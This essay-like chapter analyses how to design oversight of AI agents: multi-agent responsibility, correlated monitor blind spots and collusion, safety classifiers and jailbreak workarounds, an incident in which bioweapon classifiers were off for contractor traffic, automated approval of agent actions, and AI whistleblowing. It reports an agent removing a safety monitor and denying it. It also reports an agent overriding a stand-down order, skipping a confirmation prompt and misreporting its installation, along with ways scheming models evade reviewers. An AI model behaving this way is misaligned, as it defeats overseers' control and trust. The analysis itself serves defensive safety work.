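### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies how to divide decisions among AI agents so that no single agent can cause a disaster. The paper counts an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent could have guaranteed a safe outcome whatever the others did. A system has *k*-oversight if every possible harm has at least *k* responsible agents.

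Their example has six factories and three lakes. The factories release waste one after another, and each can choose between two lakes. The fish in a lake die only if all four factories connected to it choose that lake. If one AI agent chooses for all six factories, the fish depend on that agent alone. If one agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the last three, either can save the fish by sending one load to each lake. Because the fish die only if both agents fail, this arrangement has two-oversight and can survive one rogue agent. More generally, surviving *k* colluding agents requires (*k* + 1)-oversight.

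Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. Mohsen and Naumov also consider three agents that control two factories each, an arrangement that still guarantees only two responsible agents. They prove that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among *k* agents can too, and they give an efficient method for finding one. A company should therefore count the overseers who could each prevent a given harm, since there may be far fewer of them than it employs.

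Two-oversight resembles the third row of the table. If each of the two agents independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a harmful action gets through 1% of the time. But if each agent can stop an action on its own, there is also a 19% chance that at least one of them is corrupt and can block a harmless action. The definition also counts an agent as responsible if it could have prevented a harm, even if it didn't notice the harm coming. Two copies of the same model would count as two responsible agents even if they always overlooked the same dangers.

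### Overseers that share a model

A contractor can't bribe a deployed model in the ordinary sense, but he can bribe the people who set its threshold or write its instructions. The larger concern with AI overseers is that they may fail together. Two monitors from the same model family may have learned from the same examples that a certain kind of command is harmless. Different models can also miss the same things if their developers trained them on similar data. And if two monitors read the same summary of an agent's work, an omission in the summary can mislead both, however different they are.

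Suppose a company plants 1,000 dangerous commands and finds that its monitor misses 100. It adds a second copy with different instructions, which also misses 100. If the errors were independent, only about ten commands would get past both, but if the copies share 60 of their misses, 60 get past. The second copy then catches 90% of all the commands but only 40% of those the first one misses. A monitor that misses 200 would do better if its errors were independent of the first monitor's, because only about 20 commands would get past both. The company should therefore choose a second monitor by how many of the first monitor's misses it catches.

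These figures are invented, and the real overlap will vary with the task. Model judges favoured models from their own family, which suggests that independence is hard to achieve, but a company can't use that result to estimate how often two monitors will miss the same attack. It can estimate this with planted commands if it records which commands each monitor missed, not just total scores.

The best remedy depends on what the monitors share. If they share training, the company needs a model from another developer, a simple rule-based check or a person. If they share context, a second model reading the same transcript won't help much, but one that checks what changed in the database might. A human reviewer who sees only the first monitor's summary also shares its context.

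### Collusion or a shared blind spot

Two overseers that miss the same attack may be colluding, or they may share a weakness. The harm is the same, but the remedies differ. Incentives and barriers between the overseers can discourage deliberate collusion, but they don't fix a shared weakness, because no reward can make an overseer report an attack it doesn't notice.

Human institutions have mostly dealt with deliberate collusion. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make it easier, including a small group that interacts repeatedly, members who can observe one another, large shared gains and weak outside monitoring. A handful of agents and monitors that run together every day could meet the first two. Some regulators rotate their staff so that no inspector grows too close to an industry, and buyers use sealed bids so that cartel members can't immediately see who has broken their agreement.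 AI oversight could similarly change which monitor watches which agent, and collect each verdict before any overseer sees the others'. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language models exchanged information without an overseer noticing, so blocking the obvious channels may not be enough.

Leniency is harder to transfer to AI agents. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues propose a version for AI agents in which the first to report gets the largest benefit and those that follow get smaller ones. Leniency works because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. It may not work on two copies of a model with the same goal and the same information, since each will probably do whatever the other does, and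 which copy receives immunity may make no difference to their shared goal.

Penalties also depend on agents having a stable identity. A developer whose agent has lost its access or reputation could release it again with slightly different weights, and Idowu and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for when a modified model becomes a new one. This matters less for overseers inside a single company, because the company controls which models it runs.

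Collusion can be hard to distinguish from coincidence. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to collude. In a similar simulation, a penalty for charging more than the market average reduced the collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. The behaviour of such programs therefore responds to incentives, whether or not they intended to cooperate.

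A company can test whether its monitors share a blind spot or are protecting certain agents by giving them the same dangerous command several times and changing only which agent appears to have issued it. A monitor with a blind spot should miss the command whoever issued it, whereas one that protects certain agents should miss it mainly when it comes from them. The company can also stop the monitors from seeing each other's verdicts. If they then miss fewer of the same cases, they were coordinating or one was deferring to the other. If the shared misses continue, a blind spot is the likelier explanation, although copies of one model might also each decide to stay silent without communicating.

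## Safety classifiers and responses fixed in advance

A second overseer limits the damage one corrupt or mistaken overseer can do, but harm may continue until the second one decides. Chatbot companies therefore often connect safety classifiers to preset responses, which take effect before anyone has read the conversation.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a flagged conversation has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one does harm at a rate of *r* per minute. If reviewers take *T* minutes to respond, the expected loss from waiting is *prT*. If a wrongful block costs *c* and the reviewers' own errors are rare enough to ignore, the cost rule favours automatic blocking when

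*prT* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

The chatbot company in the earlier example flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose human review takes 30 minutes, a wrongful block does one unit of harm, and a dangerous conversation does two units per minute. Waiting for the reviewers allows 95 × 2 × 30 = 5,700 units of harm. An automatic block that takes one second allows about 3 units from the dangerous conversations and adds about 5,000 from wrongful blocks, so it does somewhat less harm in total. If a dangerous conversation does only one unit of harm per minute, waiting allows 2,850 units, and human review is better.

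The break-even rate is about 1.75 units per minute. Cutting the company's false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce false blocks to 500 and the break-even rate to 0.18. Once the automatic block takes only a second, making it ten times faster would save less than three units, so accuracy matters far more than further speed.

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is often wrong. An agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so a five-minute review is no better than a 30-minute one. Harm involving biological weapons may develop far more slowly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, summarises the company's view that a chatbot gives meaningful help with such a weapon only through repeated interaction over weeks. If so, half an hour's delay early in a project would do little harm, and the argument from speed would be weak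 in one of the areas where Anthropic blocks most strictly.

thezvi doubts this, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, and a single answer could solve one of them. Even a modest chance that he is right favours blocking at once, since the possible harm is enormous and the company can't take back an answer that someone has read.

### From a cheap screen to a closer look

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system. The developers write a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, use a language model to generate examples of each, and train classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer while the model is writing it, so the system can cut it off. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules),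 the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

When the prompt and the answer were checked separately, an attacker could tell the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. Running it on all traffic would take too much computation, so the system first screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to this larger classifier. The screen needs little computation because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already made in producing its answer. The two-stage system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of running the larger classifier on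 everything, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

Using two stages saves computation because the second stage rarely runs. Suppose the screen adds 0.2% to the computation needed to answer and the larger classifier adds 50%. If the screen passes on 2% of exchanges, the average extra computation is 0.2% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.2%. The screen can raise many false alarms, since users never notice the ones that the second stage dismisses, but it must miss few dangerous exchanges, because those it misses never reach the second stage. If the screen catches 98% of dangerous exchanges and the second stage recognises 97% of those, the system catches 95%.

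A strict second stage can also discard too much. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude with a similar sequence, which ends with people reading about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also dropped most of the true ones. This may still be worthwhile, because a filter that loses half the real cases and all but one in 185 of the false ones raises the odds that a surviving flag is real by a factor of about 90. As thezvi points out, the danger is that the lost cases may follow a pattern. A repeated problem will eventually reach a person if the filter drops real cases at random, but not if it always drops that kind of case.

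Published error rates also cover only the traffic that reaches the classifiers. If a system catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges it checks but checks only 90% of traffic, it catches 85.5% of all dangerous exchanges when attackers are spread evenly across the traffic, and none when they all use the unchecked 10%.

### Choosing the response

Blocking a dangerous request stops the harm immediately, but it gives an honest user nothing. A milder response is to send the request to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5's safeguards did with some requests when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered by invitation only. According to ai.rud.is, the main difference is that Fable's blocking classifiers cover more, and Anthropic delayed the general release until they were ready.

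Being able to route a request to a weaker model changes when a company should block it. Suppose a wrongful block does one unit of harm and a missed danger does 99. If the company can only answer or block, it should block when the probability of danger is above 1%. Suppose also that a needless switch to the weaker model does only 0.1 units of harm, and that the weaker model can't provide 80% of the harmful help. Routing is then better than answering normally above a probability of about 0.13%, and blocking is better than routing only above 4.3%. In this example, the company should interfere with more requests than it would without routing, but block fewer.

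For the chatbot company's 5,095 flagged conversations, the loss would be 9,405 units from answering normally, 5,000 from blocking, and about 2,400 from routing to the weaker model. Of the loss from routing, 500 units come from inconvenience to honest users and the rest from harm that the weaker model still enables. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that routing prevents 80% of the harm, since it prevents none if the weaker model can supply the same dangerous fact.

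Logging flags allows the company to find patterns that a single request would not reveal, though logging alone prevents no harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 is dangerous and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from a dangerous user as from a harmless one. One such request raises the probability that the user is dangerous from 0.01% to about 0.03%. Ten independent requests multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the probability to 86%. But the requests are rarely independent. A virologist's questions may all trigger the classifier for the same innocent reason, in which case ten flags provide little more evidence than one.

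Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for such patterns. ai.rud.is reports that the company had to compare many requests over time to catch several attackers who were using stolen accounts or access keys. Keeping the data is a drawback for customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of theirs, and some of them may leave.

Reviewing a whole account later gives people time to work out what the user is trying to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fraudulent dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. A request to write a dating profile or sort a list of names would look harmless on its own. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of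 such operations it finds. Account review comes too late to prevent the first harms, so it is a poor substitute for blocking when a single answer could be disastrous.

### Whether a preset response separates the roles

A preset response separates the people who choose the policy from the classifier that applies it. But detection and enforcement are still joined in each individual case, because the classifier's score determines both whether there is a problem and what happens next.

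Separating policy from application is still useful. The people who write the rule can weigh the harm of a wrongful block, which the classifier cannot do. They don't know which users the rule will affect, so they can't become attached to a suspicion about a particular user. A user who wants to bribe them would have to get the rule changed for everyone or obtain a personal exemption. But the rule adds no evidence about the case, so it doesn't correct classifier mistakes that a human reviewer might catch.

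This matters most for ambiguous requests. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways related to how easily it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, and the company listed it among attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons.

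Scientists also do research of this kind, known as gain-of-function research, for legitimate reasons. It may not be possible to tell from the text of a request whether the person works at a real laboratory, who would fund the work or what safety review it has passed. A human reviewer with only the same text might do no better than the classifier. She could ask for more information, but if she has to do that every time, blocking the request automatically and letting the person apply for access achieves much the same result.

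Blocking seems reasonable here even if most such applicants are honest, because drafting a grant application without Claude takes a scientist some extra hours, while making a virus more dangerous could kill many people. Banning the applicant on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. A preset response therefore works best when a mistake does little harm to the person affected, or when a reviewer would also lack the facts that would change the answer.

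Anthropic exempts certain users from its classifiers, which moves some human judgement to an earlier stage. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists manual vetting of these users among the company's protections. A reviewer can examine a laboratory once, using documents that no classifier would see, instead of judging every question its staff ask. However, an exemption covers dangerous requests as well as legitimate ones, and anyone who steals an exempt user's access key gets the exemption too.

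An appeal lets a human reviewer judge a case after the classifier blocks it. Suppose the company's improved classifier wrongly blocks 500 harmless conversations and correctly blocks 95 dangerous ones. If 10% of the harmless users and 2% of the dangerous ones appeal, the reviewer has about 52 cases to read instead of 595, and all but two of the appeals should succeed. This uses her time efficiently, but the other 450 wrongly blocked users get no human review. Some may not know they can appeal, and others may prefer not to explain confidential work.

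How much an appeal helps depends on the response being appealed. An appeal can restore a banned account, but a blocked answer that arrives a day late may be useless to a grant applicant with a deadline. The appeal must also add something new, such as evidence of the user's job or a reviewer who interprets the policy better. Running the same classifier on the same text will normally produce the same result.

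Appeals also reveal only wrongful blocks, because nobody who gets a dangerous answer complains that the classifier missed it. A company that adjusts its threshold mainly in response to appeals will therefore keep loosening it. To learn about misses, the company needs records of the requests it allowed, or at least of their scores.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic lacked such records for one large group of users. It first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated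 roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. The report concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the least sophisticated attackers it plans for, who are individuals or small groups with limited resources. It adds that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer, whose job is to try to make the model misbehave.

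The contractors' traffic carried a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. This one setting turned off blocking and also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged or passing it to reviewers. The later safeguards therefore had no flags to act on. If blocking alone had failed, the system would still have recorded the flags, and someone could have noticed that they were going unanswered.

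It is unclear how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip alerted the company to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them reach Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained that breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web does not link the tip to the discovery of the larger gap, so the timing may be a coincidence.

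Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcript | Number marked high risk | Number that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | Not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
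| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence that there was little blatant misuse, but weaker evidence about a careful attacker. By Anthropic's account, red-teaming would have been a good cover, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that category. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Reading the other 348 would have added little work to an investigation of 133 million exchanges.

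The short conversations also offer only limited reassurance, because the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges and one person could have gathered information across many conversations. A search for individual high-risk transcripts could miss this unless the company also grouped transcripts by contractor.

Sonnet 5 also seems to have applied a strict standard, rating only 1,197 transcripts high-risk. At its usual flag rate of 0.05%, the two-stage classifier would have produced about 66,500 flags on the contractors' traffic. The comparison is rough, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors may ask different questions from ordinary users. Still, the gap is large enough that the live system could have stopped many subtler requests that Sonnet 5 did not rate high-risk.

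Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was open, and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That assessment did not consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised the February rating to "low", and says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. thezvi thinks this is the right worry. If someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

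### Keeping the record when the block is off

Companies have good reasons to turn off blocking for some traffic, but none of these reasons requires them to stop keeping a record. Red-teamers need to see what a model would do without the classifiers, and vetted scientists need answers that other users can't have.

The safer design has three parts with separate controls. The classifier scores every request, whoever sends it. A logging service stores the score and the current settings in a file that the blocking software can add to but not change. A third component then reads the score and chooses the response. An exemption changes only this last component, so the log still records that the system would have blocked an exempt request. If Anthropic had built its platforms this way, the misplaced setting would still have let contractors get dangerous answers, but reviewers would have received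 the flags from the first day.

The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that an independent service issue a receipt before each request proceeds. A program can later compare the receipts with the requests the model answered and report any mismatch. This check can reveal a fault in the logging itself, which separate switches alone would not.

A much simpler check, an alarm that went off when a busy platform produced no flags, could probably have exposed the contractor gap. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the platforms' roughly 400,000 exchanges a day would have produced about 200 flags daily. Even if the true rate were a hundredth of that, the chance of a week without any flags would be about one in a million, so the alarm would almost certainly have caught the problem within a week.

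Such an alarm works only for platforms that the company remembers to include. The February assessment left out the feedback platforms, so a list of monitored systems based on it would have left them out too. The company should build the list from the records of the computers that run its models, since those computers must handle every request, rather than from its safety teams' knowledge of where the classifiers are supposed to be.

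The same blog post suggests regularly planting known violations as tests. These tests need to follow every route that real traffic takes and use the same settings. A test sent through Anthropic's public service would have passed throughout the eleven months, because the classifiers were working there, but one sent from a contractor's account would have failed immediately.

Blocking and logging also need separate permissions. An engineer who can exempt a project from blocking should not be able to stop the logging without someone else's approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls under development to prevent a similar mistake, in which the company's employees accidentally run agents with weaker protections than it intends.

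Separate logging has drawbacks. If the logging service fails, the company must either stop answering requests or answer some without a record. Stopping makes sense for an exempt user with access to dangerous biological information, but would be excessive for the general public, because the blocking classifiers still cover them. Permanent records also create a privacy risk, especially when they contain unpublished research. For most traffic, the company can limit that risk by storing the full text only when the score is high, and otherwise keeping only the score, time, account and settings. These brief records would show that a classifier had stopped running, but not what users had asked in the meantime.

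## What an AI monitor may do by itself

A safety classifier usually triggers one of a few responses that people chose in advance. A monitor that watches an AI agent may be able to take many more actions, especially if the monitor is itself an agent with access to files, commands and email. Whoever deploys it has to decide which of those actions it may take without waiting for a person to review the case.

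### Seven powers

Most of what monitors do falls under seven powers, listed here roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest:

| Power | Who can undo it | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the agent does | Whoever controls the log | A reader's knowledge of private material |
| Alert a person | The recipient, by dismissing the alert | The attention it took |
| Hold an action | The decider, by releasing it | The delay |
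| Deny an action | The user, by overriding the denial | A missed deadline, or a fix that came too late |
| End the session | The user, by starting again | The loss of unsaved work |
| Repair damage | An administrator with a backup | The loss of anything deleted without a copy |
| Contact outsiders | Nobody | What the outsiders have learned |

Powers further down the table generally need stronger evidence. Suppose a missed problem does 99 units of harm, a needless alert does 1, needlessly ending a session does 10, and reporting an innocent person to the police does 500. If each response would fully prevent the harm from a real problem, the cost rule sets the thresholds for the three responses at 1%, 9% and 83%. A monitor that assigns a 30% probability to an agent stealing data has enough evidence to end the session, but far too little to call the police. The order isn't strict, since refusing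 a security patch during an attack could do more damage than closing an idle session.

Even a monitor that only records needs some protection from the agent. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). If a monitor runs on the same machine as the agent, with the same permissions, the agent can limit what it records.

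Ending a session can be risky, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers this risk (OpenAI, 2025). Before an irreversible step, a model should prepare to be interrupted, for example by backing up the current state, doing a trial run or writing down how to undo its changes. It must also make sure that any helper agents obey an order to stop, because otherwise a helper could carry on with the task after a monitor had ended the main session.

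The table leaves out approval, which is rarely listed among a monitor's powers because it looks like inaction. But when a monitor replaces a person who used to approve each command, its approvals can do more lasting harm than its denials. A user can override a wrongful denial a minute later, but once an approved deletion has run, nobody can undo it without a backup.

### Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, can approve actions by itself. It works with Codex, the company's coding agent, which normally runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. Before Auto-review, users could either approve each action that went outside the sandbox or give Codex full access.

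Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests made users less safe. Some users switched to full access, and others approved commands they didn't understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written rules that let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything a programmer might want to do.

With Auto-review, a separate model (GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly) reads each request to leave the sandbox. It considers what the user wants, the surroundings in which the command will run, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or denies the action. An illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use shows what happens to 10,000 actions:

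| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. A user who gets three requests can afford to read them.

The reviewer is separate from Codex, the agent it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues separate them because an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle, and because OpenAI can test and improve the approval policy more easily in a separate model call. But the reviewer both detects problems and decides whether to approve an action, as Anthropic's auto mode classifier does, and its reasons go straight back to Codex. It can also effectively end the session, because the system stops Codex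 after repeated denials.

OpenAI tested the reviewer on staged dangerous actions and measured recall, the share that it correctly denied:

| Staged cases | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager agents that move data, weaken security or do something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a test made of whole sessions | 96.1% |

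The 99.3% recall covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI counted all its categories of attack, including destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. If those two were the only additions and all five categories were the same size, the reviewer caught about 77% of the deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let these cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Even so, 99.3% is the wrong figure for a company worried about losing a database.

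The MonitoringBench result is also easy to misread, because MonitoringBench counts a session as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. If its errors were independent, a reviewer that stopped only 66% of dangerous actions would catch about 96% of sessions containing three of them. That is good enough if the attack needs all three actions, but not if the first one deletes the data.

The snapshot gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous requests the reviewer approves. If all seven denials were correct and real cases were as hard to spot as the staged overeager ones, about 7.8 of the 720 requests were dangerous. The reviewer denied seven and approved about 0.8, or roughly 75 for every million actions. The figure is lower if some denials were false alarms. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and users with the same refusal rate would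 have approved almost seven of the 7.8. The comparison is loose because the tools and commands differed, but it suggests that Codex would have been less safe if the model had only flagged dangerous requests and left the decision to the user.

OpenAI reports that testers found commands the reviewer wrongly approved, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They also say that Auto-review isn't a defence against a scheming model, meaning one that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in the snapshot took place without the reviewer seeing them. Catching it would take other methods, such as monitoring the agent's written reasoning.

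The reviewer also acts on the user's behalf, and it approves some risky actions because she has explicitly asked for them. It therefore protects her from her agent, but it doesn't protect other people when she asks the agent to do something that could harm them.

A company could separate the roles only for irreversible actions and keep most of the convenience. The reviewer would still approve the routine network calls and small scripts that make up much of its work, but it would hold irreversible actions for the user to decide. If one in a hundred of its approvals were for an irreversible action, the user would have about seven more requests to read for every 10,000 actions. This is less practical for agents that work while nobody is watching. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before its always-on agents, called dots, take action.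 If a dot's action were held at three in the morning, it might wait hours for an answer.

### When the overseer also cleans up

Auto-review can stop a command but can't change anything on the user's machine. The overseer in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* had almost the opposite powers. It worked at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run any command its account allowed. The overseer, which used Claude Opus 4.6, ran only when the lab's head opened a session with it.

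The overseer had correctly anticipated the problem. When the lab's head shared information about a software tool, the main agent recommended installing it immediately. The overseer objected that nobody had checked the tool's security or shown a need for it. The head agreed to wait, and the overseer messaged the main agent to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the message, but nothing in the software enforced the order.

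Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked the agent for its insights from the day. It replied that the tool would solve the lab's technical problems. He answered "continué", by which he meant "go on". The agent took this as approval and began installing the tool in the same turn. When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent reran it with an option that skips the prompt. This added 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried to install another as an administrator, but ordinary account permissions blocked the second installation. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the head told the agent to stop.

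Eighteen hours later, the overseer removed only the machine-wide package. The overseer also sent the main agent a formal correction, and a "zero tolerance" rule on system changes was added to the agent's configuration during the clean-up. *Ambient Persuasion* rates the package as medium in severity and the registry damage as high, so the overseer had fixed the less serious problem. The registry damage remained until a forensic review on the third day.

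The immediate cause was that the check covered installed packages but not the registry or the file system. The main agent's account may also have contributed. The agent had told the overseer that the installation "failed because a necessary dependency" was missing, when 107 components had installed successfully. An overseer that believed this would have had no reason to look for those components.

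It isn't clear that a separate repairer would have done better. The forensic review succeeded because it was more thorough, and the overseer could have been just as thorough on the first morning. This is also a single case, from an unusually permissive system that the lead author built and ran himself. But it illustrates a general problem with letting a detector judge its own repairs. If a monitor finds and repairs 60% of the damage, then checks its work by the same method, it will miss the remaining 40% again and find nothing wrong.

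Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. An investigator who wants to know what a package did may need the package, and a file's modification time may show which command changed it. The Cincinnati lab could reconstruct events from its command logs, but a lab without such logs might have known only that the overseer had removed something.

The biggest drawback of letting a monitor repair damage may be that it needs permission to delete files and change settings, the same powers that made the watched agent dangerous. A monitor that mistakes a working database for the remains of an attack could delete it, as Cursor did at PocketOS. Recording and alerting require only read access.

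However, damage can spread while the monitor waits for a repairer. The lab's software could have loaded any of the 107 components during the three days they remained. A sensible compromise is to let the monitor contain the damage without deleting anything. It could copy the system's current state, disable the suspicious package and alert a person. A separate program could then compare every file and setting with a copy from before the incident, so finding the damage wouldn't depend on the monitor knowing what to look for. In Cincinnati, that comparison would have revealed the registry and the directories along with the package.

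### When the user seems to be the wrongdoer

In the cases so far, an agent has misbehaved and the monitor has protected its user, but an agent may also find that its user seems to be doing something wrong. Suppose an AI agent that keeps a company's accounts notices monthly payments to a supplier with no address, no staff and no deliveries. It could refuse to process the next payment, tell the manager why, alert someone else in the company, or email the police. Emailing the police is at the bottom of the table of powers, and it would make the agent witness, detector and decider at once.

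The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. No user or developer could override this rule. The Model Spec also told models to consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting its principles, but never to act directly on that aim unless someone instructed them to.

Users could still be reported despite the rule. OpenAI added that its automated monitoring looks for violations of its usage policies, and that the company may refer a case to the police after human review if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Such a report would involve several parties. The assistant helps or refuses, a separate system flags the conversation, a person judges the flag, and the company makes the report and can be held to account for it.

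The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives models a clearer duty to raise concerns, mainly about AI. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison with the August edition, describes a new principle at the highest level of authority. A model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them. It must accept that its judgement may be wrong even when it feels certain. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, or disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise the concern through legitimate channels where these exist.

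The new principle lets a model flag a problem but leaves the response to people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI would let a model warn people that they are making a mistake, but not substitute its own judgement for theirs. The Model Spec says that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. It also bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating, so a model that isn't allowed to email the police can't ask a helper agent to do it either.

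日本時事新聞 lists no change to the ban on whistleblowing between August and October 2026, and Mowshowitz finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, though neither proves that the 2025 wording survives. The October edition also suggests that the ban remains, because it requires a model to have explicit and specific permission for side effects that place a large burden on the user beyond what the request implies. An unrequested report to the police seems unlikely to meet that standard.

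Documents like these work mainly through training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and says that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does. But training only makes the intended behaviour more likely and doesn't guarantee it. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A company that wants to be sure its accounting agent won't email the police should also block the agent from sending email outside the company.

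Companies can also test for the behaviour by staging a crime and watching what the model does, but the result is useful only if a model that suspects it is being tested still acts as it would in real life. This may be why the October edition tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. OpenAI's stated reason is that consistent behaviour lets it measure safety properties accurately.

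### The case for restraint

The accounting agent sees little besides the files. The supplier may have changed its name, the payments may be test data, or the user may be an investigator examining someone else's books. Lawyers, auditors, journalists, police officers and others handle evidence of crimes as part of their jobs, so an agent that treats such evidence as grounds for suspecting its user will often suspect the wrong person. A human bookkeeper could ask a colleague or phone the supplier, but the agent may be able to ask only the person it suspects.

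Suppose 100 of one million companies using such agents are committing serious fraud. If the agents spot 80 of them and mistake innocent payments for fraud at 0.2% of the others, they raise 80 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Those alarms are tolerable if they go to someone inside each company who can check them, and the 80 correct ones may be worth the trouble. Sending them to the police instead would start about 2,000 inquiries into innocent companies, which could not withdraw the reports.

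A model that misreads a common accounting practice will also repeat the mistake everywhere it is used, while a human whistleblower who misreads a set of accounts harms only one company. An update could produce thousands of identical false reports overnight. The police might respond by ignoring reports from AI systems, including the correct ones. People could also cause false reports deliberately by planting forged documents where a rival's agent would find them.

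If assistants reported their users, that would also change what people tell them, much as the threat of suspension discouraged pilots from reporting their mistakes. A business owner who isn't sure whether her tax arrangements are legal ought to ask someone. If her assistant might report her, she may not ask it, and the arrangements will continue. Some criminals would be more careful too, so assistants would see less of the evidence that made reporting seem worthwhile.

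Letting assistants report whatever their training had taught them was wrong would also give a handful of developers the political power to set the standard for informing on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that control of AI should not be concentrated in a few hands. Legislatures normally decide which professions must report which crimes, and they can change the rules when the results are bad.

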